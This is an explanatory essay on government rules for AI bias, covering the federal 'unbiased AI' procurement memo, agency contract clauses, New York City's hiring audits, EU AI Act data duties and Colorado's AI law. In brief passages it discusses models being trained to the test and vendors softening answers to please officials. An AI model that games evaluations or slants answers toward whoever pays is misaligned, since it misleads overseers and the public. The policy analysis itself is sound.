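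The order is also lopsided, because it names one ideology, which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and gives no example from the right. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had described the order as mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". A fair rule would apply equally to a model that inserted nationalist or religious doctrine into its answers. The order's general wording could cover such a model, but its examples give officials little reason to look for one.

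### What agencies must ask vendors for

The White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order on December 11, 2025, in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and sets two levels of evidence.

| Evidence from the vendor | When agencies must request it | What it bears on |
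|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs | Always | Neither intent nor output directly |
| Model, system or data card | Always | Output, if the card includes test scores |
| System prompts, content filters, training steps that affect accuracy | If the agency wants more assurance | Mostly intent |
| Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts | If the agency wants more assurance | Output |
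| Changes made to comply with state or foreign rules | If the agency wants more assurance | Mostly intent |
| Changes made by a reseller | If the agency wants more assurance | Mostly intent |

An agency that does only the minimum could buy a chatbot without seeing any tests of political slant. That may be reasonable for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, the memo's example of a use where neutrality matters less than truth. Skipping such tests is much harder to defend for a chatbot that answers the public's questions, and Vought suggests that such systems may need more documentation.

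The requirements do not apply to national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to follow them there. For models under a free, open-source licence, agencies only need to make their own checks. AI that a contractor uses for its own administration is exempt, and agencies only have to amend existing contracts where practicable. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

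Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, which must give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies have applied the memo

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated May 8, replaces much of the test of intent with a test of outputs. Its standard contract clause requires that a system's default responses not lean consistently for or against any party, ideology or viewpoint, so a contractor could break the rule unintentionally.

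The clause also requires contractors to test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and to confirm every year that the system still complies. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost. If the contractor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. For now, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

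This is a better standard for an auditor, but its wording is too broad. An answer stating that humans are warming the climate disfavours the view that they are not. The truth-seeking principle in the same clause requires that answer, and the letter has no rule for choosing between truth-seeking and neutrality. A tester who scored neutrality alone would penalise accurate answers and reward false balance.

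The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies to use, changed its approach during the year. Its March draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, banned contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments and omitted the order's exception for judgments that a user requests. On a literal reading, a contractor whose model wrote a campaign speech on request might have violated the ban.

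The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it no longer bans embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report any change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs within seven days. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

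The March draft would have let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy discourages training to the test, but a vendor that fails a secret test cannot check whether the questions were fair. The government could solve most of this problem by publishing its scoring rules and a sample of old questions while keeping the current ones secret.

The Pentagon followed on October 20 with a memo to its acquisition leaders. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the contract language to the purchase and its risks, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The same model could therefore meet one agency's contract terms but violate another's.

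### When the government defines neutrality

The first argument for the order is that the government is a customer, and any customer can insist on accurate tools. The order leaves private sales alone and states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. It also gives vendors leeway in how they comply. Judging intent helps vendors in practice, because no developer can remove every bias that a model picks up from its data.

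Critics doubt that officials will apply the rules evenly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company responsible for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause leaves less room for this than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Both comments appear in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026).

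Many vendors sell access to models that other companies built. A trade coalition told the GSA that these contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). This is a fair objection to a requirement to guarantee neutrality, but a weaker objection to a requirement to test, because a reseller can run paired prompts on a model it did not train.

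Government control is a serious worry because officials would judge the neutrality of answers about their own policies, such as the president's immigration policy. A company that sells one model to both agencies and the public might also soften its answers for everyone to protect a federal contract. Disclosure to a contracting officer does little to prevent this, since the public may never see the documents. Publishing tests with questions approved by people from both sides would make it harder for any administration to treat agreement with itself as neutrality.

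### Rules that look at effects and data

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

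The law calls for an audit of the tool's output, so nobody has to prove a motive. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. The audit also does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

Compliance has been poor. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders cannot easily check. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

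Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. Developers must examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which addresses the lack of group labels that hampers many audits.

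Checking data is useful but cannot replace testing outputs. A hiring model fine-tuned on balanced records can still keep a preference from its pre-training, as the reward models built on Llama and Gemma did. These duties were originally due to start under the Act on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027. Article 10 does not cover an ordinary chatbot's political slant, although the Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote.

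### Colorado and the federal retreat

In April 2025, three months before the order on AI, President Trump signed another order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Agencies were to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, told its staff that by the end of September they should close complaints based only on unequal effects. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the woman in the warehouse example could still sue her employer herself.

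Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended unequal effects. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

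The department argues in its complaint that correcting unequal effects in hiring means favouring one group, because a gain for one is a loss for another (PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* quotes the passage). It is right that if the warehouse has a fixed 160 jobs and more go to women, fewer go to men. But the employer could bring about that change by replacing the rule about employment gaps with a skills test that everyone takes, which would remove an advantage that had nothing to do with the job. Adding points to women's scores instead would be disparate treatment, and federal law already forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex.

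The argument is stronger where no better neutral rule exists, because a company under pressure to even out its results may then be tempted to use quotas. The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in 2009, when it ruled against New Haven, which had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The objection to Colorado's exemption for diversity is also harder to answer, because that exemption covered intentional differences in treatment.

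Colorado's original AI law never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's suit could delay it. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, loan or housing. If the decision is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, request a review by someone with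 the power to overturn the decision.

None of these duties includes a bias audit. A rejected applicant can learn that software played a part, but not whether it rejects women more often than men. Companies must keep records for three years. These may include the version of the system they used, which would help an auditor reconstruct a disputed decision. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies to developers and users, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

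Federal policy is not entirely consistent either. The Energy Department's clause requires contractors to look for and fix systematic demographic bias in outputs, whether or not anyone intended it. That resembles the duty the Justice Department attacked in Colorado, although the clause is a condition of a sale and Colorado's duty was a law for private business.

### What an output audit can prove under each rule

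| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What an output audit can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal neutrality principle | In force for federal purchases | That a model has a slant | Whether the developer encoded it on purpose |
| Energy Department clause | In force since May 2026 | Whether default responses favour a side | Which views the evidence rules out |
| GSA clause | In force since October 2026 | Errors and unrequested opinions | Whether the contractor's efforts were reasonable |
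| Federal law on disparate impact in hiring | Still law, but federal agencies have retreated from enforcing it | Unequal selection rates | Whether the practice is necessary for the job |
| New York City's hiring law | Enforced since July 2023 | Unequal selection rates | Whether the tool picks suitable people |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Original start August 2026; Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 | Signs that the data were biased | Whether the developer examined the data properly |
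| Colorado's new law | Starts January 1, 2027 | Unequal results, which matter under other laws | Whether the company gave notice and a real review |

An audit can reveal more about intent if the tester also has the system prompt. Suppose a model's net lean on 1,000 paired prompts is 2% without the system prompt and 9% with it. The system prompt, which a person wrote, accounts for about seven percentage points of the lean. This does not prove that the writer wanted a slant, because a prompt can have unintended effects, as xAI said had happened with Grok in July 2025.

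Internal records could fill part of the gap by showing that the developer saw the 9% result and released the model anyway. That would show it knew about the slant, but not that it intended it. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, most of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that unconstitutional sex discrimination requires acting "because of" the effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, a company that noticed a slant and did nothing might not have encoded it intentionally.

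A rule that judges intent can discourage testing, because a developer that never measures slant can more easily deny knowing about it. Liability for effects can also discourage testing, since a company's own audit may become evidence against it in court. The Energy Department's clause avoids both problems better than the order does, because it requires testing and gives the contractor time to correct a fault before any penalty.
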